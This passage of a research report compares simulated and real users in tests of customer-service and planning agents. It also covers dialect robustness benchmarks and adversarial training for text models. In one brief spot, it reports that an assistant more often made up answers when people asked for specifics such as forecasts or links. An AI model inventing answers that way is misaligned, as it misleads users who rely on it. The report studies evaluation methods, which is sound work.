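Simulated users also give the agent more chances to recover from its own mistakes, because they offer alternatives more often than people do. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The human participant answered "No" and repeated "Wrong reservation" until the agent dealt with it. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and moved on to adding bags to a different one. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

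In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found even larger differences when people and models asked an assistant for help planning trips, meals, gifts and courses. They collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people and 1,856 from simulated users. The simulated users wrote 178 tokens per turn, compared with 37 for people. They were polite in 99.8% of conversations and gave only positive feedback in 99.6%, while people were polite in 4.7% and gave only positive feedback in 25%. People mostly gave no feedback. The simulated users also promised to follow the assistant's advice in 96% of conversations, compared with 14% for people.

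People also usually asked more specific questions, such as requests for weather forecasts or web links, and the assistant was more likely to make something up in reply. A simulator that doesn't ask such questions won't expose this weakness. Real and simulated users both usually settled on an overall plan before refining its parts, and both nearly always got advice that suited their request. The comparison isn't exact, because people and simulators had partly different tasks and talked to different assistant models.

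Cooperation may explain only part of the difference in success on τ-bench. The grader checks for one particular final database, so a participant who forgets the second item or picks another colour will cause a failure even if the agent does everything asked of it. The agent had lower success rates with the four simulators trained to imitate people than with people, which the Carnegie Mellon researchers attribute to the simulators' poor grasp of complex instructions. Some of the gap between 63.6% and 77.8% may have the same cause.

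### Customers who disagreed with the grader

The participants often disagreed with τ-bench's grader. They judged 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it scored as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

The database check can fail a good conversation if the customer accepts a reasonable alternative to the expected solution. But participants can also be mistaken, since someone who hears that a refund has gone through may not notice that the agent refunded the wrong order. The 33% probably also includes correct refusals, because the grader passed 81% of the conversations in which participants said that a policy had ruled out what they wanted. It would therefore be wrong to add 70.6% of the failures to the agent's success rate. It is safer to conclude that the database check doesn't measure whether customers think they got what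 they came for, so a shop that also wants to know this has to measure it separately.

Using a language model to judge the conversation introduces other errors. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the participants did, on a scale spanning two points. Its overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

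### An attempt to fix the simulator by prompting

To make simulators less polite and keep them from revealing too much, the researchers wrote a prompt based on their findings and gave it to GPT-5-mini for 50 tasks. The prompt instructed the simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Some habits improved, with polite messages falling from 44% to 28%, against 11% for people on these tasks. But the instruction to be uncertain raised expressions of uncertainty from 7%, which was already close to people's 6%, to 13%. Emotional language became rarer instead of more common. With only 50 tasks and one model, the experiment doesn't rule out a better prompt, but it shows that testers have to measure the result of each change.

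### What the index can miss

The participants were playing a role, so they had no money at stake and no reason to stay angry. They all lived in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language. A language model removed conversations in which participants hadn't followed their role well enough. This was sensible quality control, but it may have excluded some of the least cooperative people.

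The behavioural scores rely on matching words and patterns. The list of signs that a customer has changed approach includes the word "instead", so the participant who wanted to exchange a luggage set for the same one "in red instead" would probably be counted as changing approach. The measures of emotion and accusation cover every message, whether or not the agent has just made an error.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether such measures could detect a faulty simulator. They took simulators of people requesting websites, designs and other digital work, and damaged them in ten ways. One version approved broken work, for instance, and another stopped too early. When the fault was approving broken work, the behavioural part of the Carnegie Mellon index scored a normal set of conversations above a faulty set only about 55%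 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For four other faults, the figure was between 58% and 61%. The index might do better on the customer-service tasks it was designed for, but a high score doesn't guarantee a usable simulator.

Zhou and colleagues' collection of measures detected all ten faults, while three other collections detected only five or six. However, Zhou and colleagues designed theirs after seeing what the others had missed.

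### Coding, writing and shopping

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users who had no assigned role. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, extracted the user's goal from each, and had every simulator pursue the same goals. They then used a language model to describe the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers, and used software to group similar descriptions into 500 clusters.

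If P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c, Q(c) is the share of simulated ones, and M(c) is the average of the two, the gap between the populations is

½ Σ_c P(c) log(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ_c Q(c) log(Q(c)/M(c))

This measure, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the shares are identical. It grows when simulators do things that people rarely do or leave out things that people often do.

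Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the closest simulator on coding, where it differed from real users by 0.246. On writing it differed by 0.466, and only UserLM-8b came closer, at 0.411. But UserLM-8b was trained on WildChat, so it may have seen some of the test conversations.

Coding users simulated by Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected proposed solutions and asked for alternatives much as real users did, so simulators don't accept everything in every setting. But these simulated users didn't give short, businesslike commands as real users did, and they added greetings and enthusiastic thanks.

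Mixing simulators can help because they have different gaps. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the divergence on coding fell from 0.246 to 0.226, which closes about 9% of the distance to the real-user baseline. On writing, it fell from 0.466 to 0.459. Mixing Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which behave similarly, gave a worse result than using Gemma alone.

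The ranking of simulators also depends heavily on the task. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, came last of the 31 simulators on τ-bench, with an index of 46.9, but second of 24 on coding, almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A ranking based on one kind of conversation therefore can't be relied on to choose a simulator for another.

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), a shopping study by Google researchers, also varied the quality of the assistant. The researchers collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants looked for clothes with an assistant's help. About a fifth of the conversations were with a deliberately bad assistant that misread requests and searched poorly. Participants rated their feelings turn by turn and reported frustration more than twice as often with the bad assistant.

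Three simulators then took the shopper's place. The first had only a prompt, the second also received examples of similar human conversations, and the third had been trained on the human conversations. To test whether the second and third could adapt, the researchers gave them only material from the good assistant and then had them talk to the bad one. Both became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient, according to Google's blog post *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), even though it had instructions to quit if it felt too annoyed.

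When a shop tests a new agent before deciding whether to release it, simulated shoppers who stay patient with a bad agent can hide the kind of decline the test is supposed to find. The evidence comes from only one kind of bad assistant, however, and a language model judged the simulated shoppers' frustration. When the researchers compared that model's ratings with participants' own reports, the ratings exaggerated the difference between the good and bad assistants.

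Even the two better simulators were easy to detect. A classifier trained on human and simulated conversations told them apart with 99% accuracy, and a much simpler one that used only single words and word pairs reached 92%. In *SWE-Together* (2026), by contrast, four people compared real and simulated users of coding agents and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, which is close to guessing. Besides having different tasks and simulators, the two comparisons used different kinds of judges. A classifier can learn from thousands of conversations that one group uses certain words slightly more often, which a person comparing two transcripts is unlikely to notice.

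### Sounding like a customer and deciding like one

τ-bench gives each customer a goal, and both simulators and participants pursue it. Real customers can also lose interest and leave. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, therefore distinguishes communicative fidelity, which is whether a simulator sounds like a customer, from decision fidelity, which is whether it makes decisions like one.

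Chen's data came from a matchmaking service in China that uses a language model as its sales agent. Most of the customers were parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Of the 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At up to three points in each of 374 conversations, Chen gave a simulator the conversation so far and the customer's profile, and asked it for the customer's next message. A language model then rated each real and simulated message for closeness to buying, from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

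Simulated messages overstated how close customers were to buying, by an average of 0.09 points for customers who later paid and 0.40 points for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of the sampled messages, compared with 13.5% for their simulated versions. Messages that weighed up a purchase made up 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. For example, the simulator produced "How much?" where one parent had written "Busy".

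The error was largest after the agent had made a sales pitch, when real customers considered buying 45.3% of the time and simulated ones 75.2%. An agent trained on these simulated customers would learn to pitch more often than real customers would tolerate. In the returns example, a simulated customer might patiently answer a sixth question about order 4471, when a real one would have closed the chat without returning the boots.

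Chen also told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The average error over all customers fell from 0.24 to −0.04. But the simulated messages were still 0.10 points too keen for non-buyers and were now 0.19 points too reluctant for buyers. Chen concludes that the simulator could now imitate a customer losing interest but couldn't predict which customers would.

This conclusion is too strong, because some of the remaining difference between buyers and non-buyers would appear even with a perfect simulator. Customers know things about their own budgets and intentions that the conversation doesn't reveal. Suppose that, after identical conversations, half of the customers resist (scored 0) and never buy, while the other half consider the price (scored 3) and later pay. A simulator that produces each reply half of the time matches this mixture and averages 1.5. Yet it will appear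 1.5 points too keen for the non-buyers and 1.5 points too reluctant for the buyers.

The results before the new instruction are harder to dismiss, because the simulator was too keen for both groups and far too receptive to pitches. A second simulator, built on a DeepSeek model, made almost the same errors. But the data come from a single service in a culture where people often refuse indirectly, and a language model assigned every position on the scale. Chen also tested only one message at a time, so the study doesn't show how the errors develop over a simulated conversation.

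A tester can partly avoid the problem by including reluctance in the simulated customer's hidden goal. If the shop's records show that 15% of customers give up after the agent asks for the same information twice, the shop can instruct 15% of its simulated customers to do the same. It then doesn't have to rely on the simulator to choose who leaves, but it needs the records to set the percentage.

### Comparing agents with simulated users

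A simulator that overstates success can still be useful for choosing between two agents. Suppose the old version of the shop's agent succeeds 80% of the time with simulated customers and the new one 84%, while the rates with real customers are 66% and 70%. Both simulated rates are 14 points too high, but the 4-point difference between them is correct. Simulators can also repeat the same tasks overnight for every new version. The Carnegie Mellon researchers consider them valuable for this kind of fast, repeatable comparison, despite the differences they found between simulated and real users.

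Comparing two versions of an agent on simulated customers fails if one version benefits more than the other from cooperative customers. A new version might ask for the name, postcode, order number and reason for the return all at once. Simulated customers would answer in full, making the new version look faster and more reliable, but many real customers would answer only the first question.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often such reversals occur. They ranked nine agents by the reactions of simulated users in 351 sessions, and compared each ranking with one based on about 1,000 separate real sessions per agent. The best result came from the simulator in *SimulatorArena* (2025), a study that compares simulated and real users' ratings of maths tutors and writing assistants. Its rank correlation with the real ranking was 0.67, where

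rank correlation = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Nine agents make 36 pairs, so a score of 0.67 means that 30 pairs were in the right order and 6 in the wrong order. The simulator that most resembled real users overall scored only 0.44, with 26 pairs right and 10 wrong. Realistic behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee reliable rankings, and a tester has to check for both. Even these scores may be somewhat too high, because the same language model interpreted the reactions of the real and simulated users.

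One pair of transcripts shows how a simulated user can fail to distinguish between two agents' results. The user asked for a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. The simulated user called both results "perfect", even though one agent delivered the images and the other supplied only text prompts for making them with another tool.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The same human results can help correct the simulated success rates statistically. In Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* (2026), the software engineer Spurthi Tallam proposes a similar check for companies that have customer records. The simulator should give up, answer in fragments and switch languages about as often as real customers do, react to the agent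 as they do, and pick the same winner between pairs of agent versions. Tallam argues that a simulator that passes only the last check can still help choose a version, but can't show how often that version will succeed. The records also have to include unanswered messages and chats abandoned after one turn, which a company may not have saved as conversations.

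## Whether generated dialect tests predict results for dialect speakers

Researchers need results from dialect speakers to find out whether results on generated dialect messages hold for the shop's customers. The best evidence comes from reasoning questions that AAVE speakers rewrote, conversations between AAVE speakers and a shop's agent, and recordings of Chinese dialects.

### Questions rewritten by AAVE speakers

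For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite 1,216 benchmark questions on programming, mathematics, logic and planning. The resulting benchmark, ReDial, pairs each standard question with its AAVE version. The writers had to leave numbers, names and code unchanged, but they could add or drop filler words. A second AAVE speaker checked that each rewrite sounded natural, and people who didn't speak AAVE checked that it kept the essential information. In one problem, "has applied for help from the school" becomes "done ask the school fo' help".

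The models were from 2024 or earlier. When they answered directly, their average pass rate was 59.7% on the standard questions and 52.9% on the AAVE versions. GPT-4o had the largest drop, from 83.2% to 71.6%.

About four-fifths of GPT-4o's extra failures in AAVE came from the planning questions, which make up a fifth of the benchmark. These ask how quickly someone could finish a list of steps when some steps have to come before others. GPT-4o's score on them fell from 78.3% in standard English to 31.2% in AAVE, while its score on all the other questions together fell by only about 3 points. Telling it to think step by step raised its AAVE planning score to 66.2% and hardly changed the standard English one, so GPT-4o had probably been answering many of the AAVE versions without working through the steps.

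Some failures occurred because the writers had also rewritten the instructions for presenting the answer. When a question said "you gon' write a python function, python_function", GPT-4o took this as a general statement and missed that it gave the function's name. A customer returning boots gives no such instructions, so this kind of failure would not occur in the shop.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) corrected errors in ReDial, turned it into a multiple-choice test and ran newer models on it. The table shows failure rates from both versions. The last three models reasoned step by step before answering.

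| Model and version of the test | Failures, standard | Failures, AAVE | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original | 16.8% | 28.4% | 69% |
| OpenAI o1, original | 10.8% | 13.4% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5, rebuilt | 8.9% | 12.0% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 mini, rebuilt | 9.9% | 13.3% | 34% |
| Qwen 27B, rebuilt | 7.7% | 12.1% | 57% |

The table shows that the gap remains in the newer models, but it can't show a trend from older to newer models because the format changed. GPT-5.5 was only about 3 points less accurate on dialect questions, but it fails so rarely on standard questions that this drop means about a third more failures.

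### Misspellings and grammar rules did less damage

Paying people to rewrite questions is expensive, so Lin and colleagues tested whether cheaper changes to the standard questions would have the same effect. They started with misspellings, to check whether models fail on AAVE only because the text is unfamiliar. If so, equally unfamiliar misspelled text should cause as many failures. AAVE is harder for models to predict than standard English. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had a perplexity of 9.4 on the standard questions and 17.5 on the AAVE versions. The team added, deleted and replaced characters and words in the standard questions until their perplexity exceeded that of the AAVE versions.

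Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium both did worse on AAVE than on the misspelled questions at similar perplexity, but the third model, the much smaller Phi-3 Mini, did not.

Yang found a similar difference with nine small open models. AAVE lowered their accuracy by 3.09 points, while random character changes and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. One of the character changes, deleting 15% of all characters, raised perplexity more than AAVE did but caused fewer failures. A shop that tests its agent thoroughly on typing errors therefore learns little about how the agent handles dialect.

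Yang also made the models read text one character at a time, which removes the unusual word fragments that a tokenizer produces from dialect spellings. The accuracy gap widened for five models and narrowed for four, so noise that only changes how words break into fragments, such as BPE dropout, probably misses most of what makes dialect difficult for a model.

Lin and colleagues then applied Multi-VALUE's grammatical rules for AAVE to the standard questions, at four densities from 25% to 100%. Five models generally did worse as the density rose, but even at full density the drop was generally far smaller than with the human rewrites. Phi-3 Mini was again the exception, and did worse on the rule-converted questions than on the human rewrites.

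The team's explanation is that speakers change more than grammar. They looked for the words that best distinguished the AAVE versions from the standard ones, and the top five included "up", which no list of AAVE grammar would contain. The writers had used phrases such as "wrap it up" where the standard question said to encode the answer, and the rules leave such phrases out. GPT-4o also tended to lose more accuracy on questions with more of the distinguishing words (an absolute correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.26 for twelve well-documented AAVE words).

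Those correlations are weak evidence for the explanation, because both are small and close together. They may also reflect the type of question. In one planning question, the writer used "gotta" once in each of six rules about the order of steps. A count of "gotta" therefore partly identifies planning questions, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy on those.

The drop may also be smaller with rules because the human rewrites are harder than what speakers normally write. ReDial's writers converted textbook problems on request, so their text isn't natural dialect data either. One of them added "feel me?" and a running commentary to a programming question. People asked to write in dialect may use more of it than they would in their own questions. The comparison shows that rules and people produce tests of different difficulty. To find out which is closer to real use, researchers would need questions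 that AAVE speakers had asked for their own purposes.

### AAVE speakers as customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in retail tasks from τ-bench, writing their own messages to a GPT-4o agent. The researchers removed the names and personality descriptions from the task instructions. For comparison, GPT-4o also played the same customers.

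The researchers first ran all 115 retail tasks five times with the simulated customer and sorted them by the number of successes, from none to five. They then picked 18 tasks, three from each of the six levels, so that the agent's success rate with the simulated customer on these tasks was 50%. Each participant did four of the tasks, two harder and two easier. Most groups had about 40 participants, but the team found only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over.

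| Age of US participants | Agent's success, SAE speakers | Agent's success, AAVE speakers | Calibration error in points, SAE | Calibration error in points, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

The participants in the other three countries were all aged 18 to 34. The agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria. Its calibration errors were 18.9, 15.6 and 17.6 points, respectively.

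The agent succeeded 11.2 percentage points less often with AAVE speakers than with SAE speakers, a statistically significant difference after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent's 50% success rate with the simulated customer almost exactly matches its average with SAE speakers but is 10.6 points too high for AAVE speakers, the group it serves worst.

The gap between the dialects was 8 points among the youngest participants and 19 among the oldest, but this increase is only about 1.2 standard errors and could be due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the disparities as growing significantly with age, because they tested the gap within age groups, not the change between them. The differences between India, Kenya and Nigeria were also small enough to be due to chance.

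Calibration errors need similar care, because random misses at different difficulty levels add up instead of canceling out. A group of 40 people produces about 27 conversations per level, so chance would produce a calibration error of about 8 points even if the agent were equally likely to succeed with the simulator and with people. For the full group of SAE speakers or of AAVE speakers, chance would produce an error of between 4 and 5 points. The difference between 11.7 and 20.3 is therefore probably real, but most of the differences between age groups and countries could be due to chance.

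### Other simulators and the causes of failure

The choice of simulator had almost as large an effect as the dialect of the participants. On the full set of 115 tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The nine-point spread is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Newer models may play the customer better, or they may have seen the benchmark during training, but the researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

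To find out why conversations failed, the team read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty.

| Cause of failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22 | 11 |
| Customer | 18 | 28 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 1 |

The agent was the most common cause of failure with simulated customers, but with people it was the customer, who might have misunderstood the task or completed only part of it. A developer who reads only simulated failures will therefore see mostly the agent's mistakes and few human misunderstandings. However, some of the participants' mistakes, such as forgetting to ask for a second exchange, come from the experiment, since a real customer who doesn't ask for one usually doesn't want one.

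### Whether dialect wording caused the gap

The researchers kept White participants who said they mostly used SAE and Black participants who said they mostly used AAVE, and left out people who described their English as a mixture. The two groups therefore also differ in race and in everything associated with race in the United States, and the adjustments account for only some of these differences. Everyone read instructions in standard English and began their messages with a standard sentence giving an email address, so some AAVE speakers may have written the rest in standard English too. The researchers didn't count the AAVE features in the messages.

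The measurements it did take show little difference in how the groups wrote. SAE speakers averaged 12.6 words per message and AAVE speakers 12.4. Both groups were polite in about 19% to 20% of their messages, and their conversations were equally long.

The agent's mistakes differed more. It chose the right action but got a detail wrong, such as which item to exchange, in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers and 25.2% with SAE speakers. The agent misreading dialect could explain this gap, but so could participants picking a different item from the one in the instructions. A breakdown of failure causes by dialect could help decide between these explanations, but the team didn't report one.

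A stronger test would have the same bilingual participants do some tasks in AAVE and others in SAE, and would count the dialect features they used. Until someone runs it, the 11.2 points are good evidence that the agent served one group of people worse, but weaker evidence that their wording was the reason. ReDial gives better evidence about wording because it changes only the wording of each question, but no one in it is asking for something they want.

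### Tasks sorted by simulated success

On tasks where the agent had failed all five times with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of participants in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 39.0% of them. The researchers conclude that simulators make hard tasks look harder than they are and moderate tasks look easier.

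Part of the first result is probably regression to the mean. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵). Some tasks therefore reached the hardest level by bad luck, and the agent would have done better on them in a second round with the same simulator. The agent also has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row on a task with a true success rate of 80%, so some tasks reached the easiest level by good luck.

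A further experiment shows that the levels are unstable. When the researchers told the simulated customer to use fewer polite phrases and sorted the tasks again, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level. The new instruction may have caused some of these changes, but with only five runs per task, many would probably have occurred without it. The solution is to sort the tasks using one set of simulated runs and calculate the simulated success rates from a second set.

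Regression to the mean can't fully explain why the agent's success on the moderate tasks fell from 60% to 39.0%. It would pull success towards the overall average, which was 45.2% for participants in the United States, but the agent fell below that. There were only three moderate tasks, so one unusual task could have caused the extra drop. Regression also can't explain the difference in success between AAVE and SAE speakers, because both groups had tasks from the same pool, sorted in the same way.

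In the Carnegie Mellon study, by contrast, the agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent succeeded on 67.8% of the full set but only 50% of the 18 selected tasks, so the selection contains an unusually large share of hard ones. The simulated success rate was too low on those hard tasks, which offset some of the inflation on the others. Easier tasks make up more of the full benchmark. The Carnegie Mellon researchers also judged difficulty by averaging over all their simulators, so chance had much less effect on which tasks counted as easy or hard.

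### Simulators that write in dialect

In *Lost in Simulation*, GPT-4o played the customer without being told to write in dialect. It almost certainly wrote standard English, since *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) found that models continuing real AAE conversations overwhelmingly answered in mainstream English when the prompt didn't mention dialect. *Lost in Simulation* therefore shows that a standard-English customer is a poor substitute for an AAVE speaker. It doesn't test whether a simulator that writes AAVE would be a better substitute.

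The closest the study comes to testing generated dialect is an experiment that gave the simulated customer a name and a home city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, hardly changed for Nigerians and rose by 8.6 points for Kenyans. The messages contained no obvious regional language, so dialect did not cause these changes. In a second experiment, the simulated customer was told to be less polite, and the error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and rose by 2.4 points for SAE speakers. Both experiments re-sorted the tasks, which could produce shifts of this size by chance.

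Directly telling a model to write in dialect may not be enough either. Oh and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to identify dialects and write in them.

### Synthetic speech that ranks models well

The most favourable evidence for generated dialect tests comes from speech. In *PolySpeech-100*, Yang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested 22 systems on spoken reading-comprehension questions in 110 languages and dialects. Human recordings are scarce for most Chinese dialects, so the team generated speech in 19 of them. A language model rewrote each text with the dialect's vocabulary, and a speech model read it aloud in the dialect's accent. Two linguists accepted 92.4% of a sample of 500 generated recordings.

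The team also collected 300 human recordings in five of the dialects, including Cantonese and Sichuanese, and compared models' performance on these recordings with their performance on synthetic dialect speech. The correlation was 0.83, so models that did well on the synthetic speech usually did well on the human recordings too.

A high correlation is easier to reach because accuracy on the 19 synthetic dialects ranged from 18% to 84%, and almost any sensible test can tell such different systems apart. Choosing between two versions of one agent, which may differ by 3 points, is much harder. The 300 recordings also give only about 60 per dialect, too few to measure a small difference in any one of them.

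Yang and colleagues also report that accuracy on synthetic and human speech differed by less than 2 points on average. The comparison used widely spoken languages, with the speech model and a person reading the same text, and it shows that the artificial voice has little effect on accuracy. It doesn't test whether the rewritten dialect text is as hard as what speakers would say, because those languages needed no rewriting.

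### Predicting the order and predicting the rate

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It stays the same if every score in one set is multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. Suppose the shop tests three versions of its agent on both generated AAVE messages and messages from AAVE-speaking customers.

| Version | Failures, generated messages | Failures, customers' messages |
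|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 10% |
| B | 8% | 20% |
| C | 12% | 30% |

The correlation is perfect, and the shop would correctly choose version A based on the generated test. But if the shop releases only agents that fail on less than 5% of dialect messages, relying on this test would lead it to release an agent that fails on 10%. If version A fails on 3% of standard messages, the generated test also understates how much worse the agent does for AAVE speakers than for other customers, showing a gap of 1 point instead of 7.

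A more capable model tends to handle all dialect features better, so even a test of converted text with only a few of them will rank models in roughly the right order. But the test can easily understate how often an agent fails, because customers also use phrases and spellings that the converter leaves out, and each of these is another chance for the agent to fail.

A generated test can also get the average failure rate right but rank the versions wrongly. If it gave failure rates of 30%, 20% and 10% for versions A, B and C, the average would be exactly right, but the shop would release C, the worst version.

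The results from PolySpeech-100 and *Lost in Simulation* are compatible because the correlation of 0.83 concerns the ranking of several models, while *Lost in Simulation* measured a single agent's success rates. A simulator that overstates success with AAVE speakers by 10.6 points might still show correctly which of two agents works better for them, but neither study tested this.

ReDial suggests that generated tests do not understate failures by a constant factor, so the shop may not be able to correct its results by multiplying them by 2.5, the factor in the table. The grammatical rules understated the drop on human-written AAVE for most of the models but overstated it for Phi-3 Mini. A factor that the shop worked out for one model could therefore be wrong for the next, and could even adjust the result in the wrong direction.

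## Training models on generated cases

Once the shop has confirmed that its agent fails on dialect messages or vague requests, the cheapest repair to try is editing the agent's instructions. The other repairs change the model itself by training it on altered messages, large amounts of noisy text, or conversations with simulated customers.

### Editing the instructions

A developer can edit a model's instructions, or undo the edit, in minutes. Editing them works best when the model already has a skill but isn't using it. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy on ReDial's AAVE planning questions more than doubled when it was told to think step by step.

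An instruction helps less if the model can't tell when to apply it. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that book restaurants, hotels and trains for a simulated customer. They replaced some of the customer's sentences with "[inaudible]". When they warned the agent that replies might be incomplete, it asked for information five times as often after a damaged reply. But its success rate rose by only 1.9 points, and an agent that had already practised with clear customers did 1.2 points worse. Reinforcement learning with a reward for success added 16.8 points. The agents were bad at recognising what they lacked, and flagged as missing about half of the details they had received.

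### Adding generated examples to the training data

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. The shop could take requests it has already resolved, generate dialect and misspelled variants of each, and pair every variant with the action that was right for the original request. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a quantity called the loss. A common loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 when p is 90% and 0.92 when p is 40%.

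With n requests xᵢ, correct answers yᵢ and m variants xᵢⱼ of each request, the aim is

min over θ of (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ L(θ, xᵢⱼ, yᵢ)

where θ stands for the parameters and L for the loss. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, adding copies with typing errors, synonyms, and inserted or deleted words costs little and noticeably improves robustness to natural variation.

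Broken variants do more harm in training than in testing. If a spelling rule changes order 4471 to 4417 in a refund request, a test produces a false alarm that a person can discard. But a training example that still labels 4471 as the correct order teaches the model to refund an order the customer didn't mention.

Randomly chosen variants also seldom include the ones a model handles worst. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) measured how often models stayed correct when a search could replace any word with a similar one. Models trained with added variants stayed correct on 35% of film reviews and 71% of pairs of short sentences. Another method reached 75% on both. It calculates limits on how far any allowed combination of replacements could move the model's output, and trains the model to be right everywhere within those limits. The reviews are much longer than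 the sentence pairs, so a random sample probably covers a far smaller share of their possible variants.

### Training on the worst variant

Adversarial training replaces the average over variants with the worst one:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here S(x) is the set of allowed perturbations of message x, and E is the average over the training messages and their correct answers y. The inner step searches for the variant with the highest loss, and the outer step changes the parameters to reduce that loss. Training with this formula aims for worst-case robustness, rather than the average-case robustness targeted by the first formula.

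A very small model is enough to show one update. Suppose it uses a single key phrase to decide whether a message is a refund request. Each phrase has a weight w, and the probability of a refund request is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The original message contains "refund" and has two allowed variants.

| Phrase | Weight | Probability of a refund request | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refund" | 2.4 | 92% | 0.09 |
| "money back" | 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 |
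| "refnd" | −0.4 | 40% | 0.91 |

1. The inner search compares the losses and picks "refnd".
2. The slope of the loss with respect to that phrase's weight is −(1 − p), or −0.60. The loss therefore falls as the weight rises.
3. With a step size of 0.5, the weight rises by 0.30, from −0.40 to −0.10.
4. The probability for "refnd" is now 47%, and its loss is 0.74.

The search then starts again, because the worst variant can change. After six updates, the probability for "refnd" has reached 72%, and "money back" is now the worst variant. Each phrase in this toy model has its own weight, but a real language model uses the same parameters for every message. An update for one variant can therefore improve or worsen how the model handles others, including ordinary messages.

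Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, train on the original message x and the altered message x′ together. They minimize L(θ, x, y) + αL(θ, x′, y), with α set to 1 so that both count equally.

### Why the search is hard in text

Researchers developed adversarial training for images, where a program can make a pixel slightly brighter or darker and use the slope of the loss to choose the direction. Words can't be changed in such small steps, because there is no word a tenth of the way from "refund" to "repay". If a message has N words and each has M possible replacements, there are (M + 1)ᴺ − 1 altered versions. For a 20-word message with ten replacements per word, that is about 6.7 × 10²⁰. Each candidate must also keep the original meaning, which a second model or a person has to check.

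Searches such as TextFooler examine only a small fraction of these versions, but finding one example can still take up to tens of thousands of model runs, according to Yoo and Qi. They made the search faster by estimating each word's importance from a single gradient calculation instead of deleting the words one at a time. They also used a smaller model to check similarity. Their search for altered versions of 1,000 film reviews took 100 minutes, compared with 288 for TextFooler. During training, they ran the search once per pass through the data and altered only a fifth of the examples.

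On reviews of films and businesses, the model trained on generated cases correctly classified more than 70% of altered texts that had fooled an ordinary model. Training with one method of choosing replacement words also gave some protection against replacements chosen by another method. But the benefit may not extend to other kinds of change. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), training on swapped words and characters made models more robust to swaps but didn't reliably help against inserted text.

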